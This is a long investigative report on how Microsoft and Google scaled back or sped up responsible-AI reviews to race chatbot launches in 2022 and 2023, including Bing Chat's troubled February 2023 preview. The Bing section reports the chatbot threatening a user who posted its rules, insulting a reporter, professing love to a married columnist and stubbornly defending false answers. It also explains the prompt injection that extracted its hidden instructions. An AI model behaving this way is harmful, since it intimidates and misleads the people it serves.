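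On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told the team in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating it after all. One employee said the decision had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

Saving money is a more plausible motive for this second cut than for the first. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* notes that Microsoft had announced in January that it would lay off about 10,000 people, roughly 5 per cent of its workforce. Meta, Amazon and Google were also shrinking their responsible-AI teams, according to Fortune (2023). The October reorganisation can't have saved much, because it kept most of the team on Microsoft's payroll. Montgomery's talk of speed explains it better.

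### Schillace's email and the value of being first

The same month, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about anything Microsoft could fix later. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", and the difference can be a matter of weeks. The email shows how one executive weighed caution against speed while Microsoft was releasing new AI products every week, but it can't have influenced the decision to launch Bing's chatbot, which came out in February.

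Read literally, Schillace's advice covers only faults that a company can fix later, and delaying a launch over those is often a waste. But someone has to decide which faults can be fixed later. Microsoft can correct an answer the next day, but that won't help a user who has already acted on the false answer. The Ethics and Society team spent much of its effort making such judgments in advance.

His claim about winning is easier to test, at least for search, where Microsoft launched its chatbot about six weeks before Google did. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The early signs were good. By March 2023 the company was reporting 100 million daily Bing users, a third of them new since the relaunch.

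Backlinko lists Bing's yearly share of the American market, using data from the web analytics firm StatCounter. The figures appear to cover desktop computers only, since BloggersIdeas' *Bing Statistics 2026* gives the same 2025 number for American desktops.

| Year | Bing's share of US desktop searches | Change from the year before, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11.38% | −1.10 |
| 2022 | 14.17% | +2.79 |
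| 2023 | 14.25% | +0.08 |
| 2024 | 17.19% | +2.94 |
| 2025 | 17.58% | +0.39 |

Bing gained less than a tenth of a point in 2023, the year its chatbot launched. It gained almost three points the next year, but it had gained nearly as much between 2021 and 2022, before it had a chatbot. BloggersIdeas attributes the 2025 record to Windows defaults and business adoption. The chatbot may have helped, but the yearly figures don't isolate its effect.

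Google handled an average of 90.42 per cent of searches worldwide from January to September 2026, and Bing 4.85 per cent, according to MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). Google's yearly average has stayed between 89.81 and 92.63 per cent since 2010. Bing has done better in the United States. WebFX reports that Bing's share there reached a record high in 2026, with Google at 84.17 per cent. Even a small gain is valuable at $2 billion a point, but three years after the launch Microsoft remains far behind Google in search.

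Schillace could fairly object that search share is the wrong measure. Search Engine Journal notes that tools like ChatGPT are growing fast but aren't counted in the traditional figures. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks before Microsoft unveiled its chatbot, and by February 2026 OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users for it, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). That fits his rule much better, although people may also have preferred ChatGPT because it was the better product. Microsoft also stood to benefit from that success as an investor in OpenAI. In search, however, Microsoft seems to have gained very little from its few weeks' lead over Google.

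### Microsoft's staffing defence

Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. It thanked Ethics and Society for its "trailblazing work" and said overall investment in responsible AI was still rising. A spokesperson told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective", and that the Office had also taken on more work, including help with reviews of sensitive uses. Crampton told the Times that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

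On 1 May 2023, in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, she wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. In 2022, she wrote, Microsoft had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells customers access to OpenAI's models, and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. Closing what remained of Ethics and Society affected seven people.

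Her reason for the change was that no single team could make the whole company follow its principles. Microsoft had already spread its privacy, security and accessibility work across the company, and it was doing the same with its responsible-AI work. This is a serious argument, because a specialist who sits with the designers may hear of a bad idea months before a central team does, and about seven people could never have covered all of Microsoft's products.

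Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the organisation when she visited several years earlier, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

Microsoft's defence is mostly accurate. Platformer and the Times both reported that most of the team moved to other jobs in October, so Microsoft did not lay off 30 ethicists. Microsoft was also right that "hundreds" of people worked on responsible AI, although nearly two-thirds of them did so only part of the time.

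By the end of 2023, the number of people working on responsible AI at Microsoft had grown to more than 400, over half of them full time, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). At least 200 people were therefore working on it full time, up from 129 in May. Some of the new positions were in red teaming and in assessing whether products were ready to launch. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires. *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critique by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that responsible-AI staff still made up at most 4 per cent of Microsoft's AI workforce.

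These figures show that Microsoft did not give up on responsible AI in March 2023. They don't show that its investment rose through the October cut, because Crampton compared her total with 2017, when the work began, and gave no figure for early 2022. Microsoft's statements to the press didn't give an amount for the investment either. The workload was also growing, so a larger staff could still have had less time for each product.

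More recently, Microsoft has published counts of its reviews. It supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). These counts are better evidence of work done than a staff total, but they don't show how many reviews stopped or changed a product.

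Headcount also doesn't show who a reviewer reports to. A designer who moved from Ethics and Society to a product group could still be counted among Crampton's 350. But if she thinks the product isn't ready, she may now have to say so to the manager whose launch date is at stake.

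## Bing Chat's public launch in February 2023

Despite the cuts to Ethics and Society, other people at Microsoft spent five or six months testing the technology behind Bing's chatbot before the public preview opened on 7 February 2023. Within ten days, the chatbot had revealed its confidential instructions, threatened a user and told a married journalist that he was in love with it. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five questions. OpenAI had reportedly advised the company to slow down, and users in India had already complained of similar behaviour. Microsoft's executives nevertheless argued that only a public release could have exposed the problem.

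### Microsoft's safeguards before the launch

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the company's responsible-AI work for the product, gives the most detailed description of the safeguards. The work began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 before adding protections. Later, a mixed team of experts ran many rounds of red teaming on the Bing features built around the model.

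Red teaming finds examples of harm but doesn't show how common they are, so Microsoft also measured harm with a partly automated process. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to a particular kind of harmful content, and a second program used them to play the user in conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. Microsoft used the labels to score how well Bing avoided harmful content. It also measured jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and "ungrounded" answers, which contain statements that the search results don't support.

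When a user typed a question, Bing sent the model the question, the recent conversation, the top search results and a hidden set of instructions on how to behave, called a "metaprompt". The search results were supposed to keep the answer close to published text. According to the paper, the model could still add material of its own, and in early tests it did so more often with calculations, financial figures, exact dates and prices. Programs called classifiers scanned the user's words and the chatbot's reply for harmful content. If a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search.

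Microsoft also limited who could use the chatbot. People had to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account that was not a child's account. The aim was to find misuse in a small group before admitting a larger one. But Microsoft (2023) announced on launch day that it would expand the preview "to millions in the coming weeks", before it had seen how the first users fared. Staged access protects later users only if the company will delay the next stage when the current one goes badly.

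The paper is imperfect evidence of what Microsoft did before launch. Microsoft last updated it in April 2023, two months after the failures, and it combines earlier safeguards with later ones, often without dates. It is unclear, for example, whether the simulated conversations had begun by 7 February. The launch announcement is much vaguer and says that teams "are working to address" misinformation and harmful content. The metaprompt was certainly in place, because a user extracted it within two days of launch.

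Charles Duhigg interviewed Microsoft executives for a sympathetic inside account that the New Yorker published in December 2023. In one test he describes, a red-team member told GPT-4 to play a sexual predator grooming a twelve-year-old. The model did this so well that Sarah Bird, the head of responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards. Hundreds of workers chose the better answer from pairs, which trained the model to prefer answers of that kind. Microsoft also had hundreds of computers running GPT-4 converse with one another and try to provoke objectionable responses, and it revised the metaprompts after each lapse.

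Duhigg makes the testing look serious, but he also describes how executives handled objections. In 2021, Nat Friedman, who ran Microsoft's programming site GitHub, wanted to release an AI coding assistant. Executives in other divisions feared that its errors would damage Microsoft's reputation. Friedman said, "I overrode everyone and shipped it." The assistant's annual revenue passed $100 million within a year. When the image generator DALL-E 2 responded to prompts about covid-19 with pictures of empty shops, some employees worried that such pictures would feed fears of economic collapse. Kevin Scott and Bird released a version to a limited group of users, watched the reaction and decided the worry was unfounded.

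Managers could reasonably have concluded from these cases that colleagues' fears tend to be exaggerated. But experimenting with either product carried little risk, because programmers can check code before they run it and a picture of an empty shelf involves no conversation that could become an argument.

### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "the perils of rushing" its technology into Bing without more training. According to Ars Technica's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready* (2023), OpenAI suggested that Microsoft move more slowly, and one of its top concerns was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* places the warning early in 2023, which would be at most a few weeks before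 the launch.

Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. They spoke after everyone knew how the launch had gone, and anyone at OpenAI who had expressed even mild doubts in January had reason by June to remember them as a warning. OpenAI also competed with Microsoft to some extent. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) reports that Microsoft employees had worried ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", so a slower Bing might have suited OpenAI commercially.

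The report is still plausible. OpenAI waited until March 2023 to release GPT-4 to the public, although Bing was already running on it in February. OpenAI also knew the model better than most of Microsoft did, since the Journal reported that only a few Microsoft teams could see the model's code and weights, the numbers that determine its output. The advice also addressed the fault that users later found. More training can change how a model tends to respond, whereas a filter has to catch a bad response after the model has produced it.

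Microsoft said a predecessor of the DSB had approved the technology before the launch, so OpenAI's concern seems to have been advice that Microsoft was free to ignore.

### The failures of 7 to 17 February

On 9 February, Willison (2023) published extracts from Bing Chat's hidden instructions, which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had got the chatbot to reveal. The instructions named it Sydney, barred it from disclosing that name and described its rules as "confidential and permanent". Liu had used prompt injection, which involves typing text that a model treats as new instructions. It works because the developer's instructions and the user's message both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably determine which should take priority. OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) recorded the leak on 10 February.

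As more people came off the waiting list, they found that the chatbot made mistakes and then defended them. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, pointed out on 15 February that Microsoft's launch demonstration had also contained many errors. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the first two weeks, describes the chatbot insisting that it was right when it was plainly wrong. In one of the earlier complaints from India, reported by The Decoder, a user cited a tweet by Elon Musk about his purchase of Twitter, and the chatbot, presumably working from outdated training data, dismissed the tweet as a hoax. This is worse than an ordinary wrong answer because it may lead a user to stop believing something true.

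Bing Chat threatened Marvin von Hagen because he had posted its instructions on Twitter. It called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you," according to his account in *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*. On 14 February, Ars Technica reported that the chatbot had reacted wildly when someone gave it one of the site's own articles, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024).

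Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, had a similar experience. The chatbot first complained about news coverage of its false statements, then called him ugly, short and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), an NPR story republished by GBH.

In all three cases, the trouble began with something people had written about the chatbot. Bing could search the web, so each new article about its behaviour could appear among the search results that Microsoft supplied to keep its answers accurate. This grounding may therefore have helped to start some of these quarrels. Testers would have had difficulty finding this fault before the launch, when there was hardly any coverage of the chatbot.

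The best-known conversation appeared in the New York Times on 16 February. The chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it was called Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he didn't really love his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot listed sensible things to consider, then went back to saying that it wanted to love him and be loved by him.

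### Why short tests missed the problem

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported on the first seven days of the preview. The company was pleased with much of it, and 71 per cent of ratings on the AI-generated answers were a "thumbs up". But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

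Both causes make sense given how Bing assembled the model's input. At the first question, the input contains the model's instructions, some search results and a single message. By the twentieth question, it may also contain pages of conversation, so the instructions make up a much smaller part of it. The model continues the text in a likely way, and if those pages read like a quarrel or a love story, more of the same is a likely continuation. The rake episode fits this explanation, since the earlier talk of love was still in the conversation when the new question was asked.

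A tester who asks a thousand separate questions won't see this, because each question starts with an empty history. Microsoft also tested conversations, but its templates targeted specific kinds of harmful content. The paper's examples include violence, hateful speech, self-harm and illegal activity. A declaration of love to a married man is none of these, so a conversation like Roose's might have received a good score.

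Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, a post of 21 February, said that such long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". This is probably true of the tests Microsoft ran, but the company could have used a program to play the user and hold hundred-turn conversations with Bing at little cost. The tests seem to have missed the fault because Microsoft expected people to use Bing for search. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for consumer marketing, told NPR that the company hadn't expected hours-long conversations that strayed into personal matters.

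### The limits on conversation length

On Friday 17 February, the day after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the history. The limit stopped most conversations before they were long enough to go wrong, though the model behaved no better than before. Mollman reported that Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

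In its announcement of the limits, headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations contained 50 or more messages. By these figures, imposing a limit from the first day would not have kept most users from finding their answers.

Some users wanted longer conversations back, and Microsoft began raising the conversation limits after four days. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) cover the later changes.

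| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| March | 10 | 120 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

In about six weeks, the limit had risen past the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said trouble could start. The company had also made other changes, including, according to Microsoft, letting users choose a "Precise", "Balanced" or "Creative" tone and showing them how many turns they had used. So the higher limit doesn't necessarily mean that the old behaviour came back. But Microsoft gave no rate for the hostile replies in its posts of 17 and 21 February, and without one outsiders can't easily judge whether the company had fixed the problem or had decided to tolerate some of it.

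Mehdi told NPR that the disturbing conversations were "literally a handful of examples" and that the preview had by then reached a million testers. If each tester had held just one conversation, and 1 per cent of those had reached 50 messages, there would have been 10,000 conversations of about 25 turns or more. Most were probably harmless, since Microsoft said that it took a lot of prompting to produce the wrong tone. But Mehdi was presumably counting only the conversations that had come to Microsoft's attention, and many people who have an unpleasant conversation with a search engine close the window without reporting it.

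### Mehdi's case for testing in public

Mehdi told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and that Microsoft had to release it and test it with people. Scott likewise told Duhigg that "you have to experiment in public". Microsoft's *Experience Guide* (2023) openly encouraged people in the preview, all of whom had signed up voluntarily, to help report bugs.

The argument has some merit, because no laboratory could have reproduced the effect of worldwide press coverage on a chatbot that could search the web for information about itself. Microsoft also responded quickly to the public testing, imposing a limit ten days after the launch. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the centre's recommendation that, in an ideal world, new products would stay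 in the lab until companies had fully tested them and made them safe. Read literally, this stricter standard would rule out chatbots altogether, because nobody can fully test a product that accepts any question in any order.

But Mehdi's argument holds only if a company acts on what its public tests find. The trial in India had already exposed the chatbot's hostility, and one of the users who complained said he had access to it until the first week of January, about a month before the launch. A Microsoft representative had replied on the forum, yet the company released a chatbot with much the same fault to far more people.

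Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that companies have to make some sort of trade-off, because trying to anticipate every interaction may take so long that a rival gets ahead. He thought it was very unclear where to draw the line, but he had no doubt that Microsoft had released Bing irresponsibly. These views are compatible. Competition can explain why Microsoft didn't spend another six months on testing, but it is a much weaker excuse for launching without a limit on conversation length, which the company introduced a day after Roose's article, or for not heeding the complaints on its own support forum. Neither precaution need have delayed the launch, though the hurry may have left people with less time to think of them.

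Microsoft suffered little commercially. Engadget reported that Bing's traffic rose by 15 per cent after the launch and that people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. The company later opened the preview to everyone, without a waiting list. Those results alone would have given an executive little reason to be more careful next time.

### Embarrassment, errors and injury

Much of what happened in those ten days was mainly embarrassing. The leaked instructions contained nothing very sensitive, although the leak revealed a security weakness. The chatbot's threats sounded alarming, but it could only search the web and write text, so it could not carry them out. Its insults became public largely because the people it insulted published them.

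Some users were upset. O'Brien said he was "deeply unsettled" even though he knew how the technology worked, and Roose said he couldn't sleep that night. Their distress was real but mild and brief, and both were technology reporters who understood that the chatbot had no feelings. A lonely or mentally ill person might have reacted very differently to a machine that spent hours professing its love. That was a good reason to worry about releasing it to millions of people, though neither man's experience is evidence that it injured anyone.

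The factual errors attracted less attention than Sydney's outbursts but were probably the more serious risk. Someone insulted by a chatbot knows it at once and can complain, while someone who relies on a wrong figure from a company's accounts may lose money without connecting the loss to Bing. The lack of reported injuries is therefore fairly reassuring about the insults but much less so about the errors.

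## Google's change of course, December 2022 to February 2023

Microsoft was already in a hurry when ChatGPT came out, and within about ten days Google's leaders decided to hurry too. Over the next two months they told the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) to speed up AI projects, set up or at least planned a shorter review, and prepared to accept more risk. By the time two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard in March, the company had loosened the standards that had kept its earlier chatbots from the public.

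### The code red

In early December 2022, Google's executives were still defending caution. James Manyika, the senior vice president of technology and society, said Google had to be thoughtful about the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" in AI, Robison reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (2022). At a company meeting that month, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, replied that giving wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

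Inside the company, however, management had declared a "code red", and Google was reassigning departments to develop and release AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* explained on 22 December 2022 that the company feared people would start asking a chatbot the questions they used to type into Google.

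It is unclear who declared the emergency. In a January 2023 article carried by Khaleej Times, The New York Times reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, did. Pichai denied it two months later, according to The New York Times's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023). Who declared it matters little, because The New York Times's reports agree that Pichai himself overturned the company's plans.

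He also invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help. They had spent little time at the company since 2019, but in December they met with executives several times and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. Google now intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot, according to slides described in Khaleej Times.

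Google may have been moving towards a release anyway. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told the Washington Post that the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Lemoine is best known for his belief that LaMDA was sentient, and Zoubin Ghahramani's comments in early November suggest that Google had no plan to release a chatbot without tight controls by then. But if Lemoine was right, ChatGPT mainly changed the terms of a release that Google had already planned.

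### Kent Walker's instruction to the ATRC

Pichai turned to Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, who would have to persuade the ATRC. Four of Walker's employees had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting about the safety of Google's products, and their slides were finished. At 1 p.m. on a Friday shortly before Christmas, Walker told them that the agenda had changed and that they would spend the next few days making new slides, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023).

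The Times wrote that the whole company's agenda had changed in nine days. If the nine days began with ChatGPT's release on 30 November, that Friday was 9 December. This date fits the slides described in Khaleej Times, which put the ATRC meeting less than two weeks after the release.

At a meeting, Walker told the ATRC that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and he told the executives to fast-track AI projects. Some of them answered that they would maintain safety standards. Jen Gennai, the head of the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff, and the Times reviewed a recording. According to Communications Today, she said Walker talked "at" the executives and told them, "This is the company priority." She summed up the rest of his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

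The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her team but weaker evidence of Walker's exact words, which she was repeating from memory. She may have sharpened them to show her staff how much had changed. Still, the Times later called Pichai's decision "an edict" and noted that edicts were rare at Google. Walker did ask for concerns, and the executives who mentioned safety standards evidently felt able to answer him. But he seems to have wanted to hear concerns so that Google could address them as it moved toward a launch.

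A reviewer's objection could have had the most force at the ATRC, because it probably had the final say on chatbots. Walker was a member, and he also oversaw responsible innovation, legal affairs and content safety at Google, according to an undated profile by Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. If he already had those duties in December 2022, a reviewer seeking support from above would have been appealing to the executive who had just told everyone to comply.

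The ATRC also discussed products in December, including Image Generation Studio, a tool for creating and editing pictures that Google hoped to present in May 2023. Earlier in 2022, Google had kept its image generator Imagen from the public because of the model's biases.

### The green lane

According to the slides, Pichai had tried to speed up product approvals. The Times reported in January that Google had established a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve upcoming AI products more quickly. The Washington Post, citing that report, wrote only that Google had "proposed" it. In March, the Times again described a fast-track process as established, so Google had probably put one in place by the time Bard opened, though it is unclear whether Bard went through it.

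None of these articles explains which steps the faster review left out. Google could shorten a review without weakening it by cutting time spent waiting for a committee to meet. But reviewers learn about a chatbot largely by trying more conversations, and cutting the time for that means they find fewer faults.

Google also planned to let teams developing AI conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Engineers often know their product's weak points better than anyone else, but a reviewer who shares their deadline is more likely to accept a doubtful result.

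The slides listed getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation as the priorities for the search chatbot that Google wanted to demonstrate. They set what the Times called "a lower bar" for other products, for which Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. It is hard to tell which standard applied to Bard, because Google released it separately from search.

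One planned safeguard was to block certain words to avoid hate speech. This can stop slurs, but not false or dangerous answers written in ordinary words. Google was planning to release many more products, but in its own comparison, its tools for recognising hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content did worse than OpenAI's in every category. OpenAI had reported its own results, so the real gap may have been smaller, but Google's tools also fell short of human accuracy.

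### Lower scores for fairness

In December Gennai called a meeting of the Responsible Innovation group and said that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. She used Google's readiness scores as an example, according to Insurance Journal. The child safety score would stay at 100 per cent. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias in its products, she suggested that the company might not have to reach 99 per cent and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

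Take an invented writing assistant that scores 100 per cent on child safety and 87 per cent on fairness.

| Category | Invented score | Earlier threshold | Threshold Gennai suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fairness | 87% | 99% | 80–85% |

The assistant falls 12 points short of the earlier fairness threshold, so its makers have to keep working on it, but it passes under the lower thresholds without any improvement. If it had scored 82 per cent, the result would depend on which of Gennai's two numbers Google used.

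Google's method for computing the scores is not public, so it is hard to say what a difference of 15 or 20 points meant for users. If the fairness score were the share of test answers without a biased remark, a product tested on 1,000 questions could give 10 biased answers under the old threshold and 150 to 200 under the new one. But the score might have been an average of several ratings, or the share of checklist items completed.

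Gennai gave the pace of releases as her reason for suggesting a lower number. In the remarks that Bloomberg published, she didn't say that Google had learned that 99 per cent was unnecessary. There is some case for a lower number, since people disagree about whether an answer is fair, and a chatbot that handles any subject might never reach 99 per cent on an honest test. She was also speaking loosely, and it is unclear whether Google ever turned her suggestion into a formal rule.

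The change may have made little difference to Bard in particular. Its best-known weakness was making things up, and the two categories Bloomberg names, fairness and child safety, do not measure whether an answer is true.

### The 100-day deadline, the layoffs and the "experiment" label

Google gave vice president Sissie Hsiao, who led the work on Bard, and her team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Quartz reported this, citing a Wired account based on interviews with Hsiao and more than 50 current and former employees. Hsiao recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

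Quartz doesn't say which day the count began. If it began on 9 December, the hundred days would have ended on 19 March, two days before Google opened Bard to some users, so the team seems to have roughly kept to the schedule. When the deadline is fixed and the engineers are late, reviewers who come in near the end have less time, and anyone who asks for another month is asking for the chief executive's priority project to miss its target.

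On 20 January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, according to Insurance Journal. Google had counted more than 200 people in such roles in 2022, so the cuts do not show that it dismantled its reviews. But losing the head of governance while the rules were changing probably hurt more than a loss of that size usually would. Current and former workers told Bloomberg that the staff responsible for the safety of new products had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them.

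Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. In a later statement to the US Senate on Google's behalf, Tulsee Doshi wrote that the company had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early AI projects, with a focus on generative AI. Both sides could be right, since Google could have reviewed more projects than before while giving reviewers less power to delay them.

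The "experiment" label also dates from December. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them experiments. Pichai called Bard an "experimental" service when he announced it in February, and Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* introduced it in March as "an early experiment".

The word was honest, since Bard was new and unreliable, and a user who knew that was less likely to trust a wrong answer. Google had used similar language for AI Test Kitchen. But according to the employees, the leaders chose the word to protect Google's reputation. Dean had cited reputational risk as the reason for holding chatbots back. If a label could reduce that risk, Google could launch a product with the same faults and expect less blame for them.

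### The announcement of 6 February

Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft's planned event, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023). In *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), Pichai wrote that Google was opening Bard to "trusted testers" and would make it more widely available in the coming weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. He promised that outside feedback and internal testing would make sure its answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information".

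His post suggested using Bard to explain discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, and included a short animation of Bard answering such a question. Google also used the example in a Twitter advertisement that called Bard "a launchpad for curiosity", as Olson reported in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023). Bard's list of discoveries included the claim that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. But the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such image in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope's launch, according to Fortune (2023).

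The sentence is a typical hallucination because it sounds right and is close to something true. Astronomers do use the Webb telescope to find and catalogue such planets. Google could easily have checked the claim, since it had chosen the question and could read the answer before publishing it.

It is unclear who vetted the example. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake", and a Google spokesperson said that it showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", according to ForkLog. Neither remark identifies anyone who checked the answer. The error suggests that Google rushed the announcement, but it is weaker evidence about the review of Bard itself, which was still to come, because the staff who reviewed products for harm did not necessarily see the company's advertisements.

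Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday 8 February, the day of a Google event in Paris where the company showed new features but revealed little about Bard. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger report that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 per cent and the company lost $100 billion in market value. They also attribute the fall to the Paris event, which "failed to dazzle", and to the fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, although headlines tended to attribute it entirely to the mistake about the telescope.

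An executive would have reason to slow the launch if investors sold mainly because Bard was wrong, but to speed it up if they sold mainly because Google looked slow. The share price can't show which cause was larger. Google kept to its plan of opening Bard within weeks.

Many employees criticised the Bard announcement on Memegen, an internal forum for jokes about the company, calling it "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley". In one post, which many colleagues endorsed, an employee asked Pichai to return to a long-term outlook, and another post read "rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us", according to Business Insider. One employee gave senior leadership the lowest rating on Google's performance scale, and others pointed out that the fall in the share price had wiped out the gains from the layoffs, according to HotHardware's *Google Employees Slam CEO For Rushed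 Dumpster Fire Reveal*.

The posts were mainly about embarrassment and bad planning, so they show that some employees objected to the hurry, but not that they thought Bard was dangerous. A joke forum is also a poor guide to what most of the staff thought, and employees had other reasons to be angry with Pichai after 12,000 of their colleagues lost their jobs.

### The case for moving faster

Other employees thought the change was overdue. For years, staff had been sending memos about adding chat to search, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some were frustrated with the safety process because they felt that fear of bad publicity kept Google from ever turning its best technology into products. Before the code red, engineers could struggle even to get access to the company's most advanced models, a former employee told Bloomberg. They often tried ideas on other companies' models first,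 then looked for a way to get the project through Google's bureaucracy.

A company will sometimes hold back products that deserve a release when many people can stop a product and few of them gain if it succeeds. Reviewers may get the blame for approving a harmful chatbot, but nobody blames them for blocking a useful one. Google's review method did ask staff to consider the harm of not launching, but engineers evidently felt that this had not been enough, and they tended to cite the company's public commitment to ethics as a reason Google was slow.

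Supporters of a faster launch also argued that Google needed feedback from users. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's, but OpenAI had spent two years using the public's ratings to improve its models. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google after failing to get a public demonstration of LaMDA, said engagement with his new company's chatbots rose by more than 30 per cent the first time he applied users' feedback.

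Feedback probably makes chatbots better, but Shazeer's figure measures usage, and a chatbot can become more engaging without becoming safer or more truthful. Google could also have collected a good deal of feedback by gradually widening access to AI Test Kitchen, though more slowly than a rival with millions of users.

The argument that Google had lost its lead is stronger. The company published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and several of its best researchers then left to build products with it. David Ha, who had recently left Google's research group, warned that Google might be remembered for training the people who launched the technology elsewhere. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had worked on Meena, told Bloomberg he saw "some positive changes coming out of 'code red'".

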